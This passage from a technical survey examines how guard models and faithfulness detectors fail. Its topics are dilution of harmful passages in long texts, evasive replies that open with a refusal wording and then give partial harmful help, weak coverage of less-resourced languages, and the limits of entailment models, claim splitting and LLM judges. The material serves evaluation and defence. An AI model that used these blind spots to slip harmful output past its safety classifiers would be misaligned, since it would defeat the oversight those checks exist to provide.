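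Part of the gain may not be real either. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Of 135 audited replies to harmful prompts that were counted as answers under this rule, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals worded differently from the listed phrases. The models' true refusal rate was therefore higher than 32%. Karne's labels are more reliable on this point because language models judged whether each reply complied and human annotators checked a sample.

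The two studies agree that probes catch refused requests more often than answered ones. For probes that use activations just before the reply, Mishra and colleagues found ratios of 4.1 to 6.4, higher than those of the three probes in Karne's table. They accept Karne's explanation that wording affects both the probe and the model at the end of the request, but they attribute the shared misses just before the reply to the probe detecting the model's decision.

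Neither study rules out useful probes. Mishra and colleagues trained theirs on at most 2,000 examples per class and did not test designs that combine activations from several positions, so a developer with more data for one narrow harm could do better. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class also handled harmless prompts with alarming words much better than the sentence-embedding classifier. But when the threshold was set using only those prompts, the linear probe flagged 59% of the harmless prompts made to look like jailbreaks. Jev, which uses the prompt text and a written definition of harm, outperformed both the probes and the models' own refusals.

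People who deliberately try to evade a classifier can exploit any of its weaknesses and keep trying until a request gets through.

### Long texts

Many misses involve a short harmful passage in ordinary wording within a long text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful and harmless passages in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. They tested 15 guard models, counting a model's strict and loose settings separately. Average recall fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, while the share of harmless texts that the models let through barely changed.

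At the longest setting, the strict version of Qwen3Guard caught 33% of the harmful texts, down from 88%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 7%, down from 56%. WildGuard caught almost none, down from 86%, partly because about 40% of its outputs at that length contained no usable verdict. The smallest drop was gpt-oss-safeguard's, from 84% to 69%.

Guard models may miss harmful passages in long texts for two reasons. A model trained on short texts may handle any long text badly, or the surrounding harmless text may dilute the harmful passage. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues also tested texts made up entirely of copies of the harmful passage. As these texts got longer, average recall fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the rest of the text was harmless. Dilution therefore accounts for most of the loss. As the harmless text grew, the guard models' attention to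 the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

The simplest remedy is to cut the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each one separately and flag the whole text if any piece is flagged. When the piece size was adjusted to the length of the text, this raised the average F1 of six guard models on the main test from 65 to 82. It takes more computation, and across five tests it did not improve PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust. Another method, which sharpens the attention of selected parts of the guard model, raised average F1 to 76 with almost no extra computation.

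Checking pieces separately gives a harmless text more chances to be flagged. A text of 32,000 words splits into 63 pieces of up to 512 words. If the false-positive rate is 1% per piece and errors are independent, a harmless text of that length has a 47% chance of at least one flag. Chen and colleagues' F1 figures take false positives into account, but their test contained far more harmful text than ordinary traffic does. A piece may also look harmless without the rest, an objection that *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) raises to checking long texts sentence by sentence.

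Some classifiers score a response continuously as the model writes it and flag it once any score passes the threshold. A longer response gives them more chances to flag it, which can raise both recall and false positives. *TRACE* tested two such classifiers and found that, on one dataset, most of their false positives were among the longest fifth of harmless responses. Operators should therefore measure false positives and false negatives separately for short and long texts.

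The harmful texts in *LongGuard* are artificial, and a real long conversation might spread the harm over many messages. But average recall also fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was real conversations, program code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia.

### Evasive responses

Achintalwar and colleagues at IBM tested their detectors on answers from language models. The detectors did poorly on long answers because their training examples were mostly short remarks by people. They also did poorly on intricate, evasive answers, particularly those from verbose models with a lot of safety training, such as Llama 2.

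An evasive answer may contain both a refusal and harmful help. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes how current guard models can treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that the whole response is harmless. Training data could easily teach this, since a response that opens with an apology usually does refuse. But in one group of harmful prompts that Mishra and colleagues audited, only 17 of 39 replies that contained a standard refusal phrase were real refusals. Many of the others apologized and then gave partial help.

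A developer can test for the shortcut by adding a refusal to responses that a guard model correctly flags and checking whether it still flags them. As with Karne's wordings, the remedy is probably to include refusal phrases in both harmful and harmless training examples.

### Less-resourced languages

Guard models learn mostly from English examples, so they may miss more harm in languages with little training data. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every model family it tested scored highest in English. A Qwen model reached an F1 of 98.56 out of 100 in English and gpt-oss-safeguard reached 97.26, but scores were not as high in the African languages. The lower scores may reflect more false positives as well as more misses.

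Chat models show a less regular pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable to harmful prompts in English than in less-resourced languages. A model that barely understands a language may fail to give a useful harmful answer in it. These results concern chat models, not classifiers, but they are a reason to test safety in each language instead of assuming that English is always safest.

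Overall recall can hide poor performance in one language. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests in most languages but only 20% in a language that accounts for 5% of them, its overall recall is still 86.5%. A multilingual test reveals this gap only if it includes that language. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test with 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese and Turkish, and wrote the examples directly in each language from local regulations instead of translating them from English. Most of these languages have plenty of text online, so a good result on this test would be little evidence that a classifier works in Hausa or Zulu.

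Collecting harmful examples in every language would be expensive. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a classifier on translations into 13 well-resourced ones, with one or two from each group, assuming that what it learns will transfer to the rest. A training run that reduces misses in English may also increase false positives in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* checks its classifier against about 29,000 examples in 17 languages and changes the mix of training data when this happens.

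## Why unfaithful text is harder to detect than toxic text

People can usually recognize an insult without reading anything else, but nobody can tell whether the sentence "The committee approved the merger on Tuesday" is faithful without seeing its source. The sentence is faithful if the source is a set of minutes recording a six-to-three vote for the merger on Tuesday, but unfaithful if the minutes say that the committee met that day and postponed the vote.

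Suppose a test set contains 500 sentences, each paired once with a source that supports it and once with a source that doesn't. A classifier that reads only the sentence must give both copies the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, regardless of its size or training data. A toxicity classifier can learn common insults and recognize them in new texts, but a faithfulness detector can't memorize its evidence in the same way because almost every answer comes with a different source.

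### Comparing a claim with its source

To check a claim, a detector has to find the relevant passage in the source, work out what it implies and compare that with the claim. In IBM's example, where the answer gives the wrong date for the Warhol screening, a detector that only searched the source for the answer's names, place and date would find them all and pass the answer. Granite Guardian's written reasoning quotes the sentences with the two dates, links the answer's date to the birth of the man who showed the film, and marks the words "on December 24, 1922" as the error.

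Sometimes a detector has to combine evidence from several sentences. Padhi gives an example from the instructions IBM used to generate training data for Granite Guardian. The source has two short entries. One describes Peggy Seeger, an American folksinger who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years and was married to Ewan MacColl. The other identifies MacColl as the stage name of James Henry Miller. To reject the claim that Miller's wife was British, a detector has to connect Miller with MacColl, MacColl with Seeger, and Seeger with "American". It also has to avoid treating Seeger's years in Britain as support for the claim.

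A single wrong name, number or "not" can make a sentence unfaithful while leaving almost every other word correct, so the error barely changes the score of a detector that measures how similar a summary is to its source. Language models make such errors in real summaries. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) quotes a summary of an article about a title fight between Conor McGregor and José Aldo. The summary describes the fight as McGregor's eighth defence of his belt, when in the article it is Aldo's. The sentence is fluent, the number is right, and both men appear in the article.

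### Claims that need outside knowledge

Even a careful reader with the source at hand may not be able to tell whether a text is faithful to it. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person yet to wear a green jacket in 1963 and had six of them by 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so they would call the summary faithful. Someone who doesn't follow golf would find no mention of six Masters wins in the passage. Annotators also disagree about toxicity, but here the disagreement comes from how much outside knowledge they bring to the source, and annotation guidelines often don't specify how much they should use.

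Ding and colleagues therefore define separate classes for such cases. Let D be the source document, s the sentence to check, and E everything known about the world outside the document. E excludes knowledge of the language itself and is assumed not to contradict D. ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", and ¬s is the negation of s. The last column gives each class's approximate share of the benchmark that Ding and colleagues built with these definitions.

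| Class | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation and state in s has an equivalent in D | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not explicitly supported | 13% |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but D and E together ⊨ s | 9% |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s, and D and E together ⊭ s | 12% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different classes | under 1% |
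| No fact | s makes no factual claim | the rest |

The sentence about Nicklaus is out-dependent. An example of an ambiguous sentence is one saying that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but does not date the move. The sentence is therefore supported if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but fabricated if it refers to the move.

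The out-dependent class covers two kinds of sentence. Some, like the claim about the Masters, interpret something in the source. Others are true statements that have nothing to do with the source, such as a note in a summary of the Warhol passage that he was born in Pittsburgh. These also meet the definition, because E alone entails them. An operator might accept the claim about the Masters as a helpful explanation and reject the note about Pittsburgh as padding, but the label by itself wouldn't distinguish them.

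The line between out-dependent and fabricated text is also less exact in practice than in the formula, because nobody has a complete list of what is known about the world. The annotators searched the web and had to cite a reliable page for every out-dependent label, so they could have labeled a true but obscure claim as fabricated if they didn't find a source for it.

### The VeriGray benchmark

The VeriGray benchmark contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Ding and colleagues took the documents and older language models' summaries from FaithBench, an earlier benchmark, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. They left out documents that contradicted themselves or were less than twice as long as their summaries.

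Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences and reviewed the labels. Five language models, including GPT-5, then judged the sentences not labelled out-dependent or ambiguous, and the students rechecked any label that at least one model disagreed with. This recheck may slightly favour GPT-5 as a detector.

About 15% of all sentences were fabricated or contradicting. The rate was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

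An operator who allows outside knowledge would count about 6% of GPT-5's sentences as unfaithful. Another 16% were ambiguous or depended on outside knowledge, so an operator who forbids it could count up to 22%. Published hallucination rates are hard to compare unless the testers state which rule they applied.

### How well detectors did

In their main test, Ding and colleagues removed the out-dependent, ambiguous and no-fact sentences, so detectors only had to separate supported sentences from fabricated and contradicting ones. The detectors included general language models given the class definitions in a prompt, and smaller models that other teams had fine-tuned to detect unsupported claims. All figures are percentages, and unfaithful sentences are the positive class.

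| Detector | Type | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieval | Prompted | 83.6 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 82.5 | 71.0 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 79.3 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted | 60.4 | 21.3 | 90.1 | 34.5 |
| Lynx 70B | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 38.7 | 54.2 | 45.1 |
| Lynx 8B | Fine-tuned | 61.7 | 37.0 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
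| MiniCheck 7B | Fine-tuned | 60.8 | 25.7 | 55.4 | 35.1 |
| ANAH-v2 | Fine-tuned | 53.3 | 11.7 | 31.0 | 16.9 |

The best detector missed 28% of the unfaithful sentences, even though the test excluded cases on which careful people might disagree. The best fine-tuned detector missed 61%, and ANAH-v2 did little better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the prompted models, because they received the definitions used for the labels, while the fine-tuned models had learned other definitions from their training data. Reasoning before answering seems to help. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, found three times as many unfaithful sentences as DeepSeek-V3, although nine in ten of the sentences V3 flagged were unfaithful.

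Retrieval gave GPT-5 three text snippets related to each sentence, taken from web pages that the annotators had saved when they labelled the out-dependent sentences. An operator would have to search the whole web and might not find the right page, so the already small gain from retrieval could be smaller in practice.

The prompted models were much worse at recognizing out-dependent sentences, which they mostly classified as supported. With retrieval, GPT-5 was right more often when it labeled a sentence out-dependent, but it didn't find more of these sentences. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models use knowledge from their training without detecting that it is missing from the source. For example, a model with extensive knowledge of golf may treat "green jacket" as "Masters win" even if the source doesn't explain the connection. If so, a model with more knowledge won't necessarily be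 better at enforcing a rule against using outside knowledge.

A second test included the uncertain sentences. Ding and colleagues ordered the classes from contradicting to explicitly supported, took every pair of sentences from different classes, and counted how often a detector ranked the less faithful one higher. They treated each detector's answers only as faithful or unfaithful, which made ties unavoidable, and counted each tie as half an error. GPT-5 with retrieval had an error of 31.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Judging by the class shares, even a detector that perfectly separated supported sentences from all others would have an error of about 17%.

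### Leaving uncertain sentences to people

Most sentences in VeriGray are close paraphrases of the source, which are the easiest to check. An operator could automatically accept the sentences that a detector classifies as explicitly supported and send the rest to human reviewers. A detector using GPT-5 with retrieval classified more than 60% of sentences as explicitly supported. Fewer than 4% of these were unfaithful, compared with about 15% of all sentences.

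Out of 1,000 sentences, people would have to check up to 400, and at most about 24 of the 600 accepted sentences would be unfaithful. That may be worthwhile for medical or financial reports, but it would be far too expensive for a free chatbot. The reviewers would also need a rule about outside knowledge, or they would disagree about the green jacket, as the annotators of older benchmarks might have.

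### How common unfaithful sentences are

When a harm is very rare, most flags are false even if the classifier is good. This is less of a problem for faithfulness, because unfaithful sentences are probably much more common than harmful requests on an ordinary service. The balanced accuracy and recall of GPT-5 with retrieval imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. If 6% of sentences are unfaithful, as in GPT-5's summaries, about half the flags will be right. If only one text in 1,000 were positive, as in the earlier example of harmful requests, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. Everyday documents may produce fewer errors than VeriGray's documents, which come from a benchmark built to study hallucination.

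Errors add up over a whole answer. VeriGray's summaries have about five sentences on average. If 6% of sentences are unfaithful and the errors are independent, 27% of five-sentence summaries (1 − 0.94⁵) contain at least one unfaithful sentence. Independence is a reasonable assumption here, because Ding and colleagues found that an unfaithful sentence hardly changed the chance that the next one would be unfaithful. By the same calculation, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of faithful sentences will flag at least one sentence in more than a fifth of completely faithful summaries.

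### The same model on both tasks

A fair comparison of the two tasks would use the same model for both. Granite Guardian comes close to this, and its AUROC was only 0.017 higher on harmful content than on answers drawn from retrieved documents. The Ollama page for version 4.1 lists an F1 of 0.79 on safety tests and a balanced accuracy of 76.0% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with documents. These measures differ, but an F1 of 0.79 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of 79%, three points higher, if half the safety examples were harmful and both kinds of error were equally frequent. Having the model reason first raised its result on LLM-AggreFact by only 0.4 points.

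The gap may be small partly because IBM's harm category includes difficult cases. Padhi gives "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as a harmful prompt, but the person asking may have forgotten the code to an old phone. A test with many such prompts is harder than one made up of insults.

Guo and colleagues found a much larger gap with Jev, the commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities. The table shows its median AUROC for seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour they tested. The last column shows its median lead over the better of two crude classifiers, one based on word frequencies and the other on response length.

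| Misbehaviour | Benchmarks | Median AUROC | Lead over crude classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with a jailbreak | 3 | 0.965 | 0.057 |
| Following an injected instruction | 4 | 0.962 | 0.026 |
| Deception | 4 | 0.949 | 0.215 |
| Claims the source doesn't support | 6 | 0.823 | 0.186 |
| Privacy violation | 4 | 0.808 | 0.018 |
| Social bias | 2 | 0.782 | 0.257 |
| Sycophancy | 3 | 0.726 | 0.118 |

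Jev was clearly better at recognizing compliance with jailbreaks than unsupported claims. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.945 to 0.997 for jailbreaks and 0.711 to 0.924 for unsupported claims), though they are based on only three and six benchmarks, respectively. The crude classifiers' results also fit the structural argument. Subtracting Jev's lead puts them at roughly 0.91 for jailbreaks and 0.64 for unsupported claims, so words and length are much better predictors of jailbreak compliance than of unsupported claims. Detecting jailbreak compliance is an easy form of harm detection, however, because refusals are often recognizable from their wording.

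The labels could also have exaggerated the gap. Other models supplied all the jailbreak labels, and Jev generally did better on benchmarks with unvalidated, mostly model-made labels (0.949) than on those with validated ones (0.872). But Jev also scored 0.971 on a separate set of jailbreak responses labelled by people, compared with 0.755 to 0.886 on the three unsupported-claim benchmarks with validated labels. The labels therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, although the responses on the two tasks came from different models.

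A classifier can detect a problem well even when it has to compare two texts. Jev recognized that a model had followed an injected instruction almost as well as it recognized compliance with jailbreaks, although it had to compare the model's action with the instruction. Most of the deception benchmarks also required it to compare a statement with the model's own stated belief. These comparisons may be easier than checking an answer against its source, because an instruction or a belief is short, while a source can be long and an answer can contain many claims.

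Another experiment suggests that working out the verdict from the source is the difficult part. On one benchmark for unsupported claims, Guo and colleagues gave Jev the correct verdict on the claim under discussion. Among the questions that worked both with and without this verdict, the best one's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.95. The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain because only nine of the 148 responses were free of the failure.

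### Implicit hate also depends on context

Unfaithful text is only slightly harder to detect than toxic text when the hostility is veiled. Padhi illustrates social bias with two invented groups, the Karethians and the Dravaren. In one example, a user claims that society was better "when Karethians stayed at home" and has declined since they got the vote. In another, a chatbot answers a question about leadership by saying that Karethians "have been viewed as more resilient", while Dravaren are often viewed as nurturing and better suited to supportive roles. Neither example contains a slur, and as with IBM's stigma examples, the right label depends on who is speaking and why.

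IBM's implicit-hate detector had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on its main test set, slightly below Granite Guardian 4.1's 76.0% for unsupported claims. This suggests that not all toxic text is easy to detect. It doesn't show that implicit hate is harder to detect than unsupported claims, because the implicit-hate detector is older and much smaller.

A faithfulness detector normally has its evidence in the input, while a hate-speech classifier often lacks the context of a post. But people reuse coded expressions, so a hate-speech classifier can learn some of them from past posts. A faithfulness detector has to check a new source each time, and the same claim may be supported by one source but not another. Unfaithful text is therefore generally harder to detect than open insults and obvious compliance with harmful requests, but this doesn't hold for hostility that depends on context.

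### Is detection impossible in theory?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that a detector can't reliably recognize hallucination under certain conditions. The detector is given a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it, but isn't told which world is real. A language model hallucinates if it can produce any statement that isn't true in the real world.

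The detector receives true statements one at a time, possibly with repetitions, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether any statement belongs to a given possible world or to G. After each new statement, it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Karbasi and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when the detector could work out which world is real from the true statements alone. Earlier work by Gold and Angluin on learning languages showed that very few collections of possible worlds allow this.

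An invented lighthouse illustrates the problem. In one possible world, its lamp was lit every night. In each of the others, it went out for good after a particular night. A language model claims that it was lit every night. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Tell the detector over and over that the lamp was lit on night 1. If it went out after that night, the model is wrong, so the detector must at some point conclude that the model hallucinates.
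2. As soon as it does, start telling it about night 2 as well. The lamp might have gone out after night 2, so the detector must again conclude that the model hallucinates.
3. Continue in the same way for every night. The detector has now accused the model infinitely often, but the lamp really was lit every night and the model was right all along.

A detector that avoided this trap by assuming the model is right would be wrong in a world where the lamp went out. Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which each world is the set of multiples of one number, and state that no detector exists for it. That appears to be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown eventually identifies the world, but the theorem doesn't depend on this example.

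Examples of false statements remove the obstacle. If the detector receives every possible statement, each labelled "true" or "false", it can wait until a statement labelled "false" turns up in G. In the lighthouse example, one false statement about a dark night is enough. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of worlds, but the detector may have to wait arbitrarily long, and the proof assumes that all the labels are correct.

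The impossibility result doesn't apply directly to checking an answer against a source. The theorem involves no source or prompt, and it concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular sentence is unfaithful. A detector can check the sentence about the merger against the minutes without establishing which world is real, because the verdict depends only on whether the minutes support the sentence, even if the minutes are wrong.

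The theorem could still apply to how such a detector learns if one treats each pair of a source and a claim as a single statement that is "true" when the source supports the claim. A detector trained only on supported pairs might then face the lighthouse problem, because none of its examples would show where support ends. Developers avoid this by including unsupported claims in the training data. To train Granite Guardian, IBM had a language model write wrong answers that used material from the source, such as the claim that Miller's wife was British. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether detection is still possible if some labels are wrong.

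## How unfaithfulness detectors work and where each method fails

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the first Moon landing from two passages that a search tool cut from the same web page. Passage 1 reads: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969. Neil Armstrong left the lander first." Passage 2 reads: "Buzz Aldrin followed him 19 minutes later. The two men spent two and a half hours outside." The chatbot writes three sentences:

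1. Neil Armstrong was the first to leave the lander.
2. Buzz Aldrin joined Armstrong 19 minutes later.
3. They spent two and a half hours outside while Michael Collins stayed in orbit.

Collins did stay in orbit, but neither passage mentions him. If the operator doesn't allow outside knowledge, the last six words of the answer are unfaithful and the rest is faithful. Developers have at least six kinds of methods for finding such an error, which differ in what they need and how much computation they use.

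| Method | What it needs besides the answer | Computation for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | The source | Six runs of a small model (three sentences × two passages) |
| Claim splitting | The source | One call to split the answer, then a check of each claim |
| LLM judge | The source | One call to a large language model |
| Tagger | The source | One run of a small or medium-sized model |
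| Repeated samples | The model that wrote the answer, and its prompt | Ten or so extra answers, then comparisons between them |
| Internal signals | The weights of a language model, usually the one that wrote the answer | Almost nothing extra while that model writes |

All scores for the Moon answer below are invented.

### Entailment models

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. AlignScore, from 2023, is a well-known example with 355 million parameters. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe how it handles long texts, and *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) uses the same procedure:

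1. Cut the source into chunks of about 350 tokens.
2. Split the answer into sentences.
3. Estimate the probability that each chunk entails each sentence.
4. Keep the highest probability for each sentence.
5. Average these probabilities over all sentences.

For an answer with n sentences sᵢ and a source with chunks cⱼ, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ P(cⱼ ⊨ sᵢ)

A high score means that the source supports the answer, so the detector flags answers whose score falls below the threshold. If each passage is one chunk, the Moon answer might get these probabilities:

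| Sentence | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Armstrong) | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 2 (Aldrin) | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 (Collins) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The average is 0.54, so with a threshold of 0.5 the whole answer passes, including the part about Collins. Sentence 2 is faithful but has a low score because neither passage entails it on its own. Passage 1 doesn't mention Aldrin, and passage 2 doesn't say whom he followed.

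Keeping only the highest probability assumes that one chunk contains all the evidence for a sentence. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a family of small fact-checking models, makes the same assumption about documents. It found no need to relax the assumption on its test data, but that data didn't require a model to combine evidence from different documents. When the evidence is split between two passages, the simplest remedy is to put both into one input, if they fit. The Russian version of AlignScore uses overlapping chunks, which helps when a cut separates two neighbouring sentences but not when the evidence is pages apart.

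Small changes to names and numbers also cause errors. Wang and colleagues took a faithful sentence about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise and changed her name to "Mari Louze". AlignScore's rating fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. Removing the comma from "2,000 ft" in another sentence lowered the rating from 0.98 to 0.02. The missing comma doesn't make the sentence unfaithful, though whether a misspelt name does is debatable. Wang and colleagues cleaned the training data, kept about a tenth of it, and added examples with altered names and numbers. Some of the alterations changed the meaning and others changed only the form. The new model rated the misspelt name 0.44 and the number without a comma 0.86.

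The open version of Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). Vectara keeps most of the training details confidential, but the data included RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported words.

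Entailment models are cheap. According to *MiniCheck*, checking about 13,000 test examples with AlignScore cost $0.20 in rented computing time.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Sentence 3 is half faithful, and a detector can separate the two halves by splitting the answer into single factual claims and checking each one. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2026), in *Deepchecks*, describe a commercial system that does this. A small language model picks out the factual statements, a search retrieves the most relevant passages for each, another small model judges whether the passages entail the statement, and the system averages the results. RAGAS, an open-source tool from 2024, uses a general language model and reports the share of supported claims:

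faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The Moon answer contains four claims, and the source supports all except the one about Collins, so its score is 3/4, or 0.75.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can reveal errors that are easy to overlook in the whole sentence. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source, the expert disputes only the labour problems. Splitting the sentence produces a separate claim that experts disagree that weather problems are beyond the airlines' control, which the source doesn't support.

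A splitter can also leave two facts in one claim. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) used a rule-based splitter that left an arrest date and a possible prison sentence in the same claim. The source mentioned only the prison sentence. The checker gave the whole claim a support probability of 0.00, so it flagged the prison sentence along with the unsupported date.

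### Claims that lose their meaning

Sentence 3 starts with "They", which has no clear meaning once the claim stands alone. A splitter might rewrite the claim as "The Apollo 11 astronauts spent two and a half hours outside." That is false, because Collins was also an Apollo 11 astronaut and he stayed in orbit. The detector may then flag the answer for a mistake that the splitter introduced into a faithful claim.

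*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of an extracted claim about John Smith's position on government regulation that omits which regulation he was discussing. A checker might find that he opposed regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false, although the original sentence was about something else. The paper proposes restoring the missing context and treating it as unnecessary if the verdict stays the same.

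Such errors may be fairly rare with a good splitter. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, examined its splitter's output for 120 segments and found problems in 11. In five, the splitter had slightly changed the meaning, and in two it had left a word like "they" that referred to something outside the claim. Correcting the 11 segments changed their scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

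Newer splitters try to restore context before they divide a sentence. The one in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) selects what it can verify, makes the sentence understandable on its own, identifies how its parts relate, and then splits it. It can also report that a sentence cannot stand alone instead of guessing whom a pronoun like "they" refers to. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) leaves the pieces unchanged but rescores the evidence found for them against the full claim.

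Restoring a sentence's missing context doesn't always make detectors more accurate. For *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 rewrote sentences so that they could stand alone. It changed between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset, but no detector's accuracy improved. The detectors could probably resolve pronouns because they already had the right document. A system that first has to search for the document lacks that context, and a search for "They spent two and a half hours outside" could return many unrelated documents.

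### Whether splitting is worth the cost

A typical sentence in *MiniCheck*'s test data contained two to four facts, so checking each fact separately took two to four times as much computation. For GPT-4, splitting sentences into facts raised the cost of the test from $107 to $212 but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

The MiniCheck models don't need claims split into separate facts, because they are trained to check several facts at once. Splitting claims lowered the best MiniCheck model's accuracy by 1.4 points. To create training data, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, which supported the fact only when combined, and then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. To tell the two versions apart, a model has to combine evidence from within a document and notice when part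 of it is missing.

Older entailment models may still benefit from checking claims separately. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, the larger version of AlignScore was more accurate on separate claims than on whole summaries. GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, though the prompts differed.

A claim-by-claim score can also penalize text that isn't a factual claim about the source's subject. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave chatbots reference material that covered only part of a question and ran RAGAS on 20 of their answers. All 20 scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS had counted advice, arithmetic on the given figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Flagging every score below 1 therefore meant flagging every answer, which matched Mohammadi's judgment on 15 of the 20. No other threshold separated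 the five answers from the rest either. The sample is tiny, but a detector shouldn't penalize a chatbot for admitting a gap in its source.

### LLM judges and what they already know

An LLM judge reads the source and the answer and gives a verdict of "Yes" or "No". As with guard models, a developer can get a score by rescaling the probabilities of the two verdicts so that they add up to 100%.

A judge can read both Moon passages together, so it should assess the Aldrin claim correctly. The Collins claim is harder because the judge may fill the gap from its own knowledge and treat the claim as supported, as with the green jacket. If the source had misprinted "19 minutes" as "90 minutes" and the chatbot had faithfully repeated it, the judge might make the opposite error and flag the answer because the number conflicts with its own knowledge.

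In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly judges rely on their own knowledge. They gave each judge a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, for example changing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann. Half the candidates matched the reference, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

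| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Judges often rejected a candidate answer that matched the wrong reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the replacement reference was an answer the judge already treated as correct, so the judges evidently could do the task and failed because the reference contradicted their existing knowledge. Larger models weren't consistently better, and more detailed instructions or examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy dropped only slightly, which suggests that newer reasoning models are much less prone to it. A source document also gives the judge more text to rely on than a short reference answer does.

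Current judges still differ. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from true data and from deliberately false data. Kimi K3, the judge the study chose for its agreement with human annotators, rated the text from false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview found a difference three to four times as large, part of which may come from the judge's own disbelief in the false data rather than from mistakes in the text.

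### Answers that overstate the source

Judges also have trouble with answers that overstate the source. In Mohammadi's test, the material said that most programmes require a language score of 6.5, and a chatbot answered that "the score needed is 6.5". Once the chatbots were told to use only the material, most of the remaining errors were of this type. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found added or strengthened claims in 2% of its own answers to the parts of questions that the material covered, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of the same answers. Mohammadi's labels for 30 parts agreed only moderately with either judge (kappas of 0.52 and 0.61), and some of the disagreements were due to Mohammadi's mistakes.

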